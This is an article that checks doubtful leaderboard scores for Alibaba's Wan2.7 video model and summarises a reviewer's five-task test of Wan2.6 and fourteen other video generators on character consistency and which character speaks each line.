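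The public tends to hear about good rankings. Arena congratulated Alibaba on its fifth place, and the aggregator reported a first place, but nobody announces a model's absence from a text-to-video ranking in June.

Some published scores are implausible. PonPon says Wan2.7 started at the top of Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking with 1,762 points. On 8 April, five days after the earliest report of Wan2.7's launch, HappyHorse 1.0 led the ranking for video without sound with 1,355 ±11 points from 5,062 votes, according to *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026). Its rating was almost the same in June. A model with 1,762 points would have beaten HappyHorse 1.0 in 91% of comparisons. PonPon also gives LTX-2.3 Pro 1,484 points, but in June Artificial Analysis gave it 958 in the ranking with sound, and no LTX model had more than 1,134 in the ranking without sound.

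### A hands-on test of Wan2.6

A reviewer can examine details that a rating leaves out. About two months before Wan2.7 came out, dantaylorwatt's *AI video supertest* gave five tasks to 15 video models, including Wan2.6. The results therefore apply to the model that Alibaba set out to improve. It remains unclear how well Wan2.7 does on the same tasks, or in a real short drama or advertisement.

One task required two shots separated by a cut. The first shot had to show an elderly woman's hands around a teacup, with a gold signet ring on her middle finger, and then zoom out to a small room full of toy ducks and Christmas crackers. After the cut, the same woman had to appear in surgical scrubs, removing an appendix, with the ring now on a necklace.

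This is a harder test of consistency than the café scene. The woman has to stay the same while her clothes, the room and the position of the ring all change, so a model can't succeed by copying the first shot. No model got everything right. Most had trouble putting the ring on the correct finger, and every one of them turned it into a pendant after the cut.

Veo 3.1 did best at keeping the woman and the look of the scenes consistent, although it gave her two rings and left out the zoom. Kling 3.0 followed the camera directions but didn't keep the woman the same. PixVerse V5.5 merged the two scenes into one shot, in which a woman pulled a smaller cup and a knife out of her teacup while a second woman in scrubs sat in the corner. dantaylorwatt found Wan2.6's second shot "pretty unsettling" but doesn't say whether the problem was the face, the ring or something else.

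Two other tasks tested whether voices came from the right characters. In one, a clay animation, a frog was the only speaker and had to burp and then say "greetings!" Wan2.6 included the main elements, but the burp and the word came from two different mouths.

For the conversation, dantaylorwatt uploaded a picture of himself in three guises and asked for three British men discussing the weather. Only Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1 had all three talking in turn as he wanted. He doesn't mention Wan2.6 here, but it evidently fell short, since nine of the 15 models could produce sound and he describes the results of the other eight. Seedance 2.0 and Vidu Q3 avoided mixing up the speakers by cutting to each man in turn. He had hoped for something else, but this technique is useful for scripted dialogue because showing one speaker per shot leaves the model fewer people to match each line to.

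The faults the review reports are more informative than its ranking of the models, because it gives only one result per model and task, so luck could have played a large part in the ranking. If two models were equally good and every task had a winner, one of them would still win at least four of the five tasks 37.5% of the time.

The ring scene would also make a good test for Wan2.7. A user could write it as two timed shots, run it with several seeds, and count how often the cut appears, how often the face matches and how often the ring hangs from the necklace. A vote would combine all three into a single preference.
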